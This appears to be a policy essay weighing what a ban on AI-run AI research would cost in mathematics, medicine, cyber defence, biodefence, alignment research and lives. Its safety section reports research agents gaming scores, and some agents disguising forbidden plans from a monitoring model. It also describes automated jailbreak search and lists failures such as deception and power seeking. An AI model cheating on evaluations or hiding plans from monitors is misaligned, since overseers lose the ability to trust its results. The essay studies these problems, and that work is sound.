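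The proof is already useful to mathematicians whose results assume the Riemann hypothesis, but it hasn't yet helped anyone understand why the hypothesis is true. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages, and that he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Someone still has to extract the ideas, which could take better models, years of human work, or both.

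Most sciences fall between mathematics and medicine. Work in theoretical physics or computer science often needs only a calculation or a program to check it, so *s* should be high. Chemists and materials scientists have to make a substance and measure it, which is slower, although they rarely need to wait a year for each result the way doctors do. In an interview that Gamble (2026) published in October in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, Codreanu similarly said that the tasks AI isn't yet good at still hold back discovery. If AI-controlled robots learned to run experiments cheaply, *s* would rise in the laboratory sciences too.

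### Benefits that need no better general model

The values of *s* above apply to discoveries that require better AI, but many possible benefits don't require it. Only about half of the scientists whom Codreanu and colleagues surveyed use AI every day, so the rest could probably get more out of today's models. A ban on AI-run AI research would let them keep using those models, unless it included something like the Sanders–Casar precursor clause.

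Some of the problems on Clune's list hardly depend on AI progress. Engineers have known how to make water safe to drink for more than a century, and people who still go without clean water mostly lack money, pipes or a government that maintains the pipes. Clune writes that society would have to completely rethink how it allocates resources. AI can help more directly with free personal tutoring, but today's models can already do much of that.

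Specialised AI would also survive a narrow ban. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, is the best-known example, and Codreanu and colleagues counted more than 2,600 specialised models across the sciences. Insilico's drug-design tools and Nimbus's simulations have produced candidates that reached phase 3 trials. None of these would need a frontier model that designs its own successor. Some supporters of a ban think specialised AI could deliver nearly all the benefits.

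I doubt that a ban would cleanly separate general models from specialised ones. Codreanu and colleagues found that scientists use them together, general models for coding, analysis and writing and specialised ones for predictions. General models also help far more people. Fengli Xu, a professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing, said in sciencenews.dk's *Using AI gives researchers a career boost* that few people raise their hands when he asks lecture audiences whether AlphaFold would help their research. When he asks whether a junior PhD student would help, which is much more like the help a general model gives, 80 to 90% say yes.

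A ban worded to cover all AI-run AI research would prohibit an AI agent from training a better model of protein structures, even though that model could never design a new frontier model. An exemption for specialised systems would solve most of this problem.

A ban would most delay the benefits that need much stronger general models, such as an explanation of Alzheimer's or a reliable way of choosing among a hundred untested hypotheses. These benefits are also the hardest to predict, because success in mathematics doesn't show that a model could do the same in biology. A mathematician can give Claude everything it needs to work on a conjecture, but the facts that would explain Alzheimer's may not be in any dataset yet, and collecting them from patients may take years.

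### Cheaper care

Patients would also benefit if AI made ordinary treatment cheaper and easier to get, but the main obstacle to this is often permission. In October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments to new patients without a doctor's visit (Becker's Hospital Review, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, 2026). The state already let another company's AI renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common drugs for chronic conditions.

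Utah loosens its supervision of Nolla in stages. A doctor must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, a doctor reviews each decision after it is made, and from then on only a weekly sample. The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients put on their skin.

Current models can easily choose an acne cream from a short list. Patients in other states are waiting for a regulator to allow it, so *s* is close to zero and a ban on AI-run AI research would delay this kind of care very little. Slower falls in the price of running models would hardly matter either, because a doctor's time costs far more than the few pages of text an AI system needs to handle such a case.

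For more difficult care, such as diagnosing chest pain without a doctor, an AI system would have to be extremely reliable, and regulators would be right to wait for better models. Even then, they would probably want to see how it did with real patients first. Utah's stages work somewhat like a clinical trial. However good the model is, Nolla has to treat 100 people before the state relaxes its checks at all, and 500 before the state moves to weekly samples.

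## Defence against cyberattacks and biological threats

In computer security, a ban would slow attackers as well as defenders, whereas slower drug development helps nobody. Both attackers and defenders now use AI to look for flaws in software, and defenders benefit only if they find and repair a flaw before an attacker uses it. How much defenders would lose under a ban depends on how far ahead of attackers they are, and on what share of the flaws their models find can be repaired in time.

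### From a flaw to an installed repair

A software vulnerability is a mistake in a program's code that lets someone do what the program should prevent, such as reading another customer's messages. Defenders can have an AI model search the code for such mistakes. Someone then has to check that each reported flaw is real, the program's maintainers have to write and release a patch to fix it, and everyone who runs the program has to install the patch. An attacker can exploit the flaw on any computer where the patch hasn't been installed.

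AI has become very good at finding software flaws. Language models found under 20% of the flaws in CyberGym, an academic test, at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security firm VulnCheck, counts 93,450 new vulnerabilities recorded in 2026 up to November 9. The technology site Clubic reported that the total had passed 100,000 by mid-November, more than twice the figure for all of 2025, and that VulnCheck attributes most of the rise to AI.

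Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 security flaws in October, more than in all of 2020, its previous record year, when it fixed 1,261 (Krebs on Security, *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*, 2026). It fixed another 1,093 in November. A year earlier, it was averaging about 100 a month (Krebs on Security, *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities*, 2026).

Attackers never use most of these flaws. By mid-October 2026, the US government had added only 26 Microsoft vulnerabilities that year to its catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to exploit. Tsarfaty and Begam (2026) likewise found in *What exploited vulnerabilities have in common* that real attacks concentrate on a small share of recorded flaws. Counting every patch as a prevented attack would overstate the benefit many times over.

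Software flaws are also being found faster than they are fixed. In April 2026 Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gives security teams access to its strongest models. The company also searches open-source programs for flaws and lists those it reports to maintainers in a public ledger. VulnCheck's reviewer, Patrick Garrity, counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in the ledger and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported, according to Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Between September and November, Anthropic's models found nearly 12,000 more candidate flaws, while the number marked as fixed rose by 15.

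The figure of 217 is too low, though. Anthropic's disclosure dashboard (2026) lists 629 flaws for which maintainers have released a patch. According to KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, Garrity used a narrower status in the ledger, and neither number includes flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco find in their own products and quietly patch. The analysis adds that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, recorded Anthropic's earlier figures for reports and patches, so they can be compared over time.

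| Anthropic's open-source findings | May 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of reported | 6% | 12% |

The number of patches grew more than sixfold, so maintainers are getting faster. But even if all 629 patches fixed flaws that Anthropic had reported by late May, maintainers would have fixed only 39% of those flaws after more than five months. The number of reported flaws without a patch rose from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500.

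Not all of that backlog is dangerous. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a widely used program for transferring data, received 45 reports and had assessed 34 by early November. Of those, 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were minor. Sorting such reports takes time from the people who write the patches. Anthropic has so many findings that human checking slows its work too, and its *coordinated vulnerability disclosure* policy is to agree with maintainers on a pace they can sustain before sending any project many reports.

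For much open-source software, then, the bottleneck is checking and repairing flaws, so a model that finds more of them would mostly lengthen the queue. A model that could repair them reliably would be much more useful. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked two frontier models to patch six serious real flaws. The models rarely closed every known route of attack without breaking something else. They often repaired only part of the vulnerable code, or added a check that passed the tests but left the underlying mistake in place. Both models are older than today's best, which may do better. If trustworthy automatic patching is still a year away, a permanent ban on AI-run AI research would delay it by about seven months at METR's paces.

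Patches also have to reach the computers that need them. Poireault's *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (2026) reports that organisations take a median of 87 days to patch a flaw that attackers are known to exploit, according to Moody's, the credit-rating company. The data are from February, before Microsoft's record months. Attackers are much quicker. CrowdSec's *What 500,000 servers saw* (2026) tracked 332 exploited flaws and found attacks on 36% of them within a day of publication and on 85% within 30 days. Companies often test each update before installing it, because a bad one can break other software. Better AI could probably speed up that testing, but it can't make companies install updates they ignore.

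### Weaknesses in cryptography

Early knowledge of a weakness matters most in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages secret and proves who sent them. A weakness in a cryptographic method affects every program that uses it, and replacing the method can take years, whereas a mistake in a single program can be fixed with one patch. Attackers can also store encrypted messages today and read them once they learn how to break the encryption, so each year of delay in switching to a safer method exposes another year of messages.

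A cryptographic method is easy to replace if nobody depends on it yet. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures that would resist quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that its Mythos Preview model, working with one researcher, had found a weakness that effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to the news site PostQuantum.com, and no user had to change anything. If the weakness had been found after the US adopted HAWK, companies would have had to remove it from every product that relied on it.

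The next discovery concerned cryptography already in use. In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, Anthropic (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the methods that protect the internet. They have told the US government and are keeping the details secret. The weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer US post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics.

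Defenders therefore already have a safer alternative, and the warning gives them a reason to switch to it sooner. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish moving their own systems several years from now, but they now plan to finish in the first half of 2027 and to move critical systems earlier.

If a ban had delayed those unreleased models by seven months, the warning would probably have come about seven months later. That would do little harm if attackers also had to wait for equally strong models to find the weaknesses. But the weaknesses have always been there, and a foreign intelligence agency with good mathematicians might find them with less help from AI. The joint statement cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. She was writing about cryptography research, which would stay legal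 under a ban on AI-run AI research, so her argument applies only to the stronger models that cryptographers could have used.

A ban could also weaken the testing of new cryptographic methods. Cryptographers trust a method because many people have tried and failed to break it. If the available models are weaker, a method with a flaw like HAWK's is more likely to pass review and end up in products, where replacing it is expensive.

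### Defenders and attackers under a ban

Using AI to find a flaw in a web browser isn't AI improving AI, so a narrow ban would still allow it. Defenders would keep the models they have and lose only the stronger ones that would have come later. Thousands of reported flaws are still unpatched, so most defenders would have plenty of work to do.

The Sanders–Casar precursor clause would be much worse for security teams, because it also covers models that can hack into computers. Teams that obey the law would have to give up their best tools, while criminals could keep using open-weight models they had already downloaded.

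Defenders also have a head start because AI companies decide who gets a strong model first. Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that Anthropic now offers security teams three tiers of access, which a narrow ban wouldn't prevent. But the head start is short. The UK AI Security Institute estimates that open-weight models trail frontier models by four to seven months in cyber capability, down from six to ten. That is barely enough time to check a flaw, write a patch and install it, even when everyone works promptly.

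If a ban held everywhere and slowed all developers from a pace of 1.9 to 1.18, attackers would also wait longer for stronger models, and the same gap in capability would last about six to eleven months. Maintainers and system administrators would work about as fast as they do now, so they could finish more repairs before attackers caught up. This assumes the makers of open-weight models rely on AI-run research as heavily as Anthropic does. If they mostly copy the leaders, their lag might not grow.

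Attackers would gain if the ban didn't hold everywhere. Developers outside it who kept up a pace of 1.9 would close a gap of four to seven months in about 11 to 18 months and then pull ahead. Defenders could use any models those developers released but would have lost their head start. RUSI, a British defence think tank, expects AI that finds security flaws to spread, and notes that the Chinese company 360 Digital Security Group has reported significant progress with its own system.

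For most organisations, poor security practice is a more basic problem than the strength of their models. On November 24, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, but found that good security practice could prevent "nearly everything" it had seen. Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (2026) describes attackers who combine ready-made hacking tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access. None of the weaknesses they exploited was new. An AI agent can now find in minutes a forgotten password key that might once have gone unnoticed for years, but the owner only needs to delete the key. For attacks like these, *s* in the delay formula is close to zero.

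The agency's finding covers only attacks that somebody noticed. Today's AI tools are noisy, but the agency warns that future ones may be stealthier. By December its tone had changed, and NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* warned that progress in frontier models alters the risk for every organisation. Good practice is also getting harder to follow, because it includes installing patches promptly and Microsoft alone now issues ten times as many.

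David Chismon, a senior technologist at the NCSC, thinks AI will help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automatic defences aren't yet mature enough to rely on. If he is right, a ban that held everywhere could leave defenders better off for a while. They would lose out later, because systems that detect and stop intrusions without human intervention would improve more slowly.

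### Vaccines, treatments and early detection

Defence against a biological threat, whether natural or deliberate, also depends on many steps that AI can't speed up. In January 2020, Moderna and US government scientists settled on the design of a COVID-19 vaccine within two days after the virus's genome was published. American regulators authorised it eleven months later. A perfect AI designer would have saved only those two days. Most of the remaining time went to testing the vaccine and preparing to make it in bulk.

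The design was quick because researchers had studied related viruses and already knew which protein to target. They have looked for an effective HIV vaccine for four decades without finding one. A new pathogen that was equally hard to vaccinate against would make *s* much higher, and a ban could then give up a great deal.

Treatments may depend less on AI, at least at first. One of the most useful early discoveries about COVID-19 was that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid that doctors had used for decades, reduced deaths among patients on ventilators by about a third. A large British trial found this in roughly three months because it could enrol patients at hospitals across the country. To detect outbreaks early, laboratories can already sequence genetic material from sewage and search it for unfamiliar pathogens. Better models would help them interpret unusual sequences, but many places don't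 collect sewage samples.

The Sanders–Casar precursor clause might also cover a model with enough knowledge of viruses to design vaccines, because such a model could probably help design biological weapons too.

If a ban held everywhere, it would also delay stronger models that could help someone make a dangerous pathogen. That delay might help defenders more in biology than in software. A company can send a patch to millions of computers in a day, but a vaccine has to go through trials, factories and clinics, so an attacker could benefit from a new model long before defenders do. The benefit of a delay would depend on whether governments used the time to build vaccine factories and monitor sewage in more places, neither of which requires better AI.

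## Research on making AI systems safe

AI systems now do part of the research meant to make AI safe, so a ban on AI systems improving AI systems could slow that research. Much of it concerns *alignment*, which means getting an AI system to behave as its developers and users intend, and it often involves one model testing, grading or training another. Unless lawmakers write an exception, the ban would cover a model that makes its successor more honest as well as one that makes its successor better at programming. The loss depends on how much safety research AI can do, and on whether an exception for that research would also allow research that makes AI more capable.

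### How models test and train other models

Developers used to have people compare pairs of a model's answers and pick the better one. In training with AI feedback, another model makes these comparisons using written principles such as "don't help anyone build a weapon". A reward model then learns to predict those choices, and reinforcement learning makes the first model more likely to give answers that the reward model scores highly. Anthropic published a well-known version, Constitutional AI, in 2022. A broad ban would cover this method because one AI system's judgements directly change another. Developers could go back to human graders, who are slower and cost more.

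Other methods look for prompts that make a model misbehave. One is Rainbow Teaming, which Clune lists among the safety work that he and others at his company have done. Researchers set up a grid with types of harm along one side and styles of attack along the other. A model takes a prompt from the grid and rewrites it to fit a different square, and the model under test answers the new prompt. If a judge model rates this answer as more harmful than the answer to the prompt already in that square, the new prompt replaces the old one. After many rounds, the grid holds a varied collection of successful attacks, which developers can train the model to refuse.

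Clune's second example, Automated Capability Discovery, looks for abilities that nobody thought to test. One model invents tasks and ways to score them, and a second model attempts them. The first model notes surprising successes and failures and uses them to invent the next tasks.

AI also helps researchers study what happens inside a model. In 2023, OpenAI had GPT-4 describe what each of the roughly 300,000 neurons in the much smaller GPT-2 responds to. GPT-4 then used each description to predict the neuron's response to new text, and the researchers scored the description by how well the prediction matched the actual response. Most descriptions scored poorly, but people could hardly have written so many by hand. More recently, Anthropic introduced "introspection adapters", which train a model to report behaviours it picked up in earlier training.

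A narrow ban would probably allow most of this testing, since finding a flaw in a model doesn't improve the model. But developers test models mainly to fix them, and a ban could forbid AI systems from doing the fixing.

### Agents that run alignment experiments

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an April 2026 experiment in which a weak AI model supervised a stronger one. The weak model stands in for people supervising AI systems smarter than themselves. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, which shared results on a forum, closed far more of the performance gap than two human researchers had. People gave each copy a different, deliberately vague starting point. Without these, the copies soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still did almost three times as well as the researchers.

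The agents had developed their methods on a dataset of chat answers, and the methods worked less reliably on other tasks. The best one closed 94% of the gap on mathematics but only 47% on programming. The second best closed 75% on mathematics and made programming results worse. Wen, Qiu and colleagues report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that they also tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's actual training system, which was the test closest to real use. Scores rose by half a point, which could easily be noise. They tried only one method at that scale, and they suspect the gain was small because they used a simple way of reading the model's preferences.

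The agents also cheated. On math problems, one found that the most common answer was usually right, so it ignored the weak supervisor. Others worked out correct answers by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether their score went up. Wen and colleagues had tried hard to prevent cheating but had predicted none of these tricks. Anthropic disqualified the entries it caught.

A larger experiment followed in August. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents ten kinds of bad behaviour to fix in small open-weight models. For each behaviour, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read earlier results, propose a training method and describe it in a short paper. A monitoring model checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on the test questions.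 The agent then trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate program scored the result on several safety benchmarks. Methods that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions didn't count.

This table shows what share of the gap to a perfect safety score the best method closed. The figures come from the first version of *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026).

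| Failure | What the model does wrong | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal | 96% |
| Deception | States what it has privately treated as false | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in a document | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Gives harmful help when someone disguises the request | 67% |
| Social bias | Treats people differently by demographic group | 60% |
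| Privacy violation | Reveals personal information | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful actions to gain an advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims its source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently without knowing | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

Twenty-eight people with experience in AI safety spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the ten failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The best human idea closed 10% of the gap on jailbreaks and 12% on sycophancy. Each agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, so five agents working for 6.4 hours cost about $128, plus the cost of the chips. The human researchers earned $150 an hour, or up to $1,200 for one idea.

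The comparison favours the agents, because the human researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas. The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which scored well partly by luck. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems. But luck can't explain the whole result, because the top method for every failure also improved scores on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains also carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large, though these were still far smaller than frontier models. The paper's revised title drops the word "reliably".

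Starting the agents from human ideas did not improve their results. But *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) found in October that people still played a pivotal role in coming up with ideas when the task was to create new benchmarks. The two findings are consistent if agents are good at raising a score but people are still better at deciding what to score. Anthropic's vague starting points in April may have helped for a similar reason.

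The August experiment most relevant to a ban used Claude Sonnet 5 to train an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training examples. Training on the best set, which had only about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the safety gap. The Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released after its full alignment training closed 72%. The early version had already received some of that training, and nobody checked whether the improvement would last through further reinforcement learning on other tasks. Even so, an AI system improved a stronger successor, which a broad ban would forbid.

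### Whether a ban would leave AI less safe

The safety argument against a ban is that human researchers can't keep up. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) argues that automating alignment research becomes more important as AI begins to build itself. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) states that using AI to speed up safety research is the labs' main plan for alignment. If so, a ban without an exemption for it would take that plan away. Clune's third reason for working on self-improving AI is that the same methods can find a model's weaknesses and automatically patch them.

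Before any of these experiments, law professor Peter Salib warned more generally in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024) that rules aimed at unlikely dangers might "even impede breakthroughs that could help to make AI safe". He thought self-improvement was one of the less likely dangers, because an AI system with goals of its own would have reason to fear a more capable successor. That reasoning is about systems that choose for themselves whether to improve, so it applies less well today, when companies direct their models to do the work. A badly aimed rule could still impede safety breakthroughs, however. Salib supports careful regulation of AI.

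Supporters of a ban can reply that it would slow capabilities too, giving human researchers more time to study each model. At METR's paces of 1.9 without a ban and 1.18 with one, each step in capability would take about 1.6 times as long under the ban. Suppose AI help makes safety research *k* times as fast, and a ban removes all of that help. Safety research per step would then change by a factor of 1.6/*k*. Researchers would get about a quarter more done if *k* is 1.3, but only about half as much if *k* is 3. If a perfect exemption let safety research keep its AI help, they would get about 60% more done.

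Nobody has measured *k*, and it probably varies widely between kinds of safety research. Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, separates running experiments from the conceptual work of deciding what alignment means and how to measure it. Running alignment experiments takes nearly the same abilities as running capabilities experiments, so AI should speed up both by similar amounts. Cotra estimates that AI software is advancing two to three times as fast as before. If most of that increase comes from AI, *k* for experimental work would be above the break-even value of 1.6. For conceptual work, *k* may still be close to 1 because there is no score to raise. If so, a ban would leave researchers with fewer experiments per step in capability but more time for conceptual work.

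Which kind of work is scarcer matters more than the average. frmsaul thinks agents could take over problems with a numerical score and free people for the rest, such as judging whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models. Under a ban, people would have to run the experiments themselves, which would use up some of the extra time the ban gave them. But Chen and colleagues worry that alignment may improve more slowly than capability even with AI help. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each took half an hour to test. More serious failures may appear only when an AI system works on its own for days, and fixing those would take many long and expensive runs. If they are right, the gap between capability and safety would widen without a ban, which strengthens the case for slowing capabilities.

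### Mistakes that nobody notices

A harder problem is that people can't easily tell whether safety research has succeeded. A capabilities researcher can train a model, test it and know within hours or days whether it got better. A safety researcher can't safely test whether a model would do something terrible if it had the chance, because the test would mean giving it that chance. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that AI-run alignment research could therefore convince everyone that a dangerous model is safe, even if no AI system tries to sabotage the work.

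Part of the argument is that agreement between studies is weaker evidence when they share assumptions. Suppose ten studies all conclude that a model is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is 0.2^10, or about one in ten million. But if all ten rest on the same assumption, which has a 20% chance of being false, they could all be wrong 20% of the time. Agents that are copies of one model are especially likely to share assumptions, and they can produce far more studies than anyone can compare.

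Bowkis and colleagues expect mistakes by AI systems to be harder to spot than those by human researchers. Training that rewards human approval removes only the errors people notice. Some errors would also be unlike any a person would make. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that saves a test for deceptive behaviour in a file called "scheming_test.py", a name the model under test can read.

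The experiments of 2026 probably overstate what a ban would give up in the hardest parts of safety research. The agents did well where people had already supplied a good way to score the work, and a high score on known failures is weak evidence about failures not yet found. AI might still help people check this harder work, however, through debate, in which two AI systems argue about a claim and a person judges. A broad ban could hold back this possible solution by forbidding the use of debate to train models.

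### Writing an exemption

Lawmakers could try to avoid these losses by exempting research whose purpose is safety, as Anthropic's 14-day wait does. But the same experiment often serves both safety and capabilities. Anthropic's April experiment was safety research, yet its score measured how well a model judged chat answers, mathematics and code. A method that uses weak supervision to draw out a strong model's full ability would help any developer that lacks enough correct answers to train on. Preventing reward hacking also serves both purposes, because a model that stops exploiting flaws in its scoring learns more of what its developers wanted to teach it.

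The research agents are just as hard to classify. Chen and colleagues have published their code, and someone who replaced the safety benchmarks with programming tests would have much of what automated capabilities research requires. Cotton-Barratt doesn't consider speeding up the automation of alignment experiments a priority, because the abilities involved overlap so much with those used in capabilities research. An exemption that encouraged companies to build better safety agents would also bring them closer to building the agents the ban is meant to prevent.

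A rule based on results would be harder to evade than one based on purpose. Chen and colleagues already reject any method that makes a model significantly less capable. A regulator could also reject any method that makes a model significantly more capable. Much of the August work might pass, since its aim was to leave capabilities roughly unchanged, but the April work would fail. The regulator would need far more tests than the three used in August, which would have missed a gain in programming. It also couldn't stop a company from later applying what it had learned to a capabilities project.

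Limiting the exemption to small models would be simpler. It would protect almost all the published experiments and do little to advance the most capable models. But Anthropic's method failed when the company tried it on a full-size model, so researchers need to find out which methods still work at that scale. Under a size limit, they could still discover fixes on small models, but they couldn't have an AI system test them on the models that people worry about.

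Khanna's auditors could instead review projects one at a time, but not by hand if agents propose methods as fast as they did in the August experiment, which produced 1,601. A monitoring model in that experiment approved each method's exact code before training began, and a regulator could require a similar monitor with a rule against capabilities work. A later check found cheating in 39 cases. Most of these agents had rerun a method hoping for a luckier score, but eight had tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of those eight reached the top three. However, the agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection, and a company with a large commercial interest in the decision might try harder.

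The easiest exemption to enforce would cover only testing. AI systems could search for harmful prompts, look for unexpected abilities and examine other models' inner workings, but people would have to design every fix and run the training. Under wording like the Sanders–Casar precursor clause, researchers would also need permission to possess the models. A testing exemption would keep the warnings AI can give but lose most of the speed of the August experiment. It might not be enough for the Sanders–Casar bill's own plan to remove dangerous capabilities from existing models, because removing a capability usually means retraining the model, and the new department would have to wait for people to do that.

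## Estimates of the total cost in lives and output

The largest estimates of what people would lose without more advanced AI assume that it could slow or stop ageing. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) starts from the 170,000 people who die every day. Superintelligence could prevent many of these deaths, so he compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. A day's delay would lead to 170,000 more deaths only if AI ended all deaths on the day it arrived. Estimating the total lives lost to a ban therefore requires assumptions about how many deaths AI would prevent and how long the ban would delay this.

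### Bostrom's surgery argument

In Bostrom's simplest model, people alive today have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence. With it, medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%. At that rate people would live another 1,400 years on average. If launching superintelligence now has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it still raises life expectancy when

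(1 − x) × 1400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%. He repeats the calculation for a gain of only 20 years, in case AI never solves ageing itself. The condition is then (1 − x) × 60 > 40, and the highest acceptable risk falls to 33%. If life after superintelligence were also twice as good, that limit would rise to 67%.

Both thresholds compare launching now with never launching. A ban on AI-run AI research would do neither, since people would go on improving AI more slowly. Bostrom's second model, which asks how long to wait, is closer to the question. The risk starts at p₀ and falls by a fixed percentage each year as safety research advances. Meanwhile people keep dying at the old rate, m₀ = 1/40 a year, and after a successful launch the rate drops to m₁ = 1/1400. The wait that gives the longest life expectancy is

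t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

where r is the continuous rate at which the risk falls. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, waiting doesn't help at all. The formula gives these waits:

| Risk at the start | Falls 1% a year | Falls 10% a year | Falls 50% a year | Falls 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | none | none | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | none | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
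| 50% | none | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

Most of the waits are short because the average person has a 2.5% chance of dying in each year before the launch. When the starting risk is low, research has little danger to remove. Very fast research removes most of the danger within a year or two, and very slow research usually removes too little to justify the deaths during the wait. Waiting for a decade is justified only when the starting risk is high.

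However, the model greatly overestimates how many people would die during a short wait. In a world of 8.2 billion people, a death rate of 2.5% a year would mean about 205 million deaths a year. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 a day comes to 62 million a year, or about 0.76%. The real rate is much lower because most people are young and will die decades from now. Using 0.76% instead of 2.5% in the formula lengthens the wait for a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year from eight months to about 11 years. Allowing for the ageing of today's population would shorten the wait slightly, but it would still be more than ten times his answer.

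Bostrom also expects safety research to go fastest once researchers can study a system capable of superintelligence. He therefore favours reaching that point quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment. A ban on self-improvement would put the delay before such a system exists, when he thinks delay improves safety less. Supporters of a ban could answer that self-improving AI might pass through the later stage before anyone managed to pause it.

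People who agreed on the risks would still disagree about the best date, because a healthy 25-year-old can wait longer than someone who is old, sick or poor. The old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and may not live through a long wait, so Bostrom thinks giving them extra weight shortens the best delay.

### Objections, and an earlier paper that favours delay

Critics object that the calculation counts only the length and quality of the lives of people who are alive now. Most people also want their children to do well and humanity to continue. Bostrom replied that he was working out what one moral view implies, and that he doesn't consider it the whole truth. He also pointed out that concern for other people can favour speed, because people love their parents as well as their children.

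One critic tested how much the restriction matters by letting people give up some life expectancy for the sake of future generations. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year. Bostrom's formula gives a wait of 8.8 years, by which time the risk is 32%. If people accept a life expectancy 10% below the model's maximum, they can wait about 22 years, and the risk falls to 16%. This modest concern for future generations more than doubles the wait, so the short delays depend heavily on excluding that concern.

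A more pointed objection starts from Bostrom's footnote saying that x can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. On that reading, the first inequality would equally justify killing 97% of people to give the other 3% a life expectancy of 1,400 years. Almost everyone would find that monstrous. To anyone who cares at all about future generations, the original gamble is even worse, because the 3% could rebuild, whereas a failed launch would leave no survivors.

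Bostrom answered that the simple model was meant to show only when life expectancy rises, not which risks are acceptable. He also thinks that deliberately killing people may differ morally from letting a technology go ahead, and that many people care about unequal outcomes as well as unequal chances. These are fair replies to the charge that he would approve of the killing, but they don't address the point about rebuilding, which depends on whether future people count.

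*Astronomical Waste* (2003) estimates that if humanity eventually settles other star systems, each second of delay loses the chance of more than ten trillion human lives. It still concludes that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than speed, because galaxies last for billions of years. A delay of a million years wastes only a small part of that time, while extinction wastes all of it. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point is therefore worth a delay of more than 10 million years, since one per cent of a billion years is 10 million years.

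The two papers are consistent, since the earlier one noted that someone who cares only about existing people should put more weight on speed. Their different starting points matter far more than any estimate of how much a ban would slow AI. If future generations count roughly as much as living people, even a century's delay is trivial compared with a small change in the risk of extinction. The same reasoning would count just as strongly against a ban that made extinction slightly more likely, for example by leaving AI development to less careful people.

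### How much risk economic growth is worth

More advanced AI might raise incomes as well as lengthen lives. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) weighs higher incomes against the risk of extinction. In its first example, AI raises economic growth to 10% a year, and each year of using it has a 1% chance of killing everyone. People in the United States value a year of life at about $250,000, or six times the average person's yearly consumption of $40,000. A 1% chance of losing everything is therefore as bad as losing 6% of consumption. Growth of 10% is worth more than that, so in this example it makes sense to use the AI.

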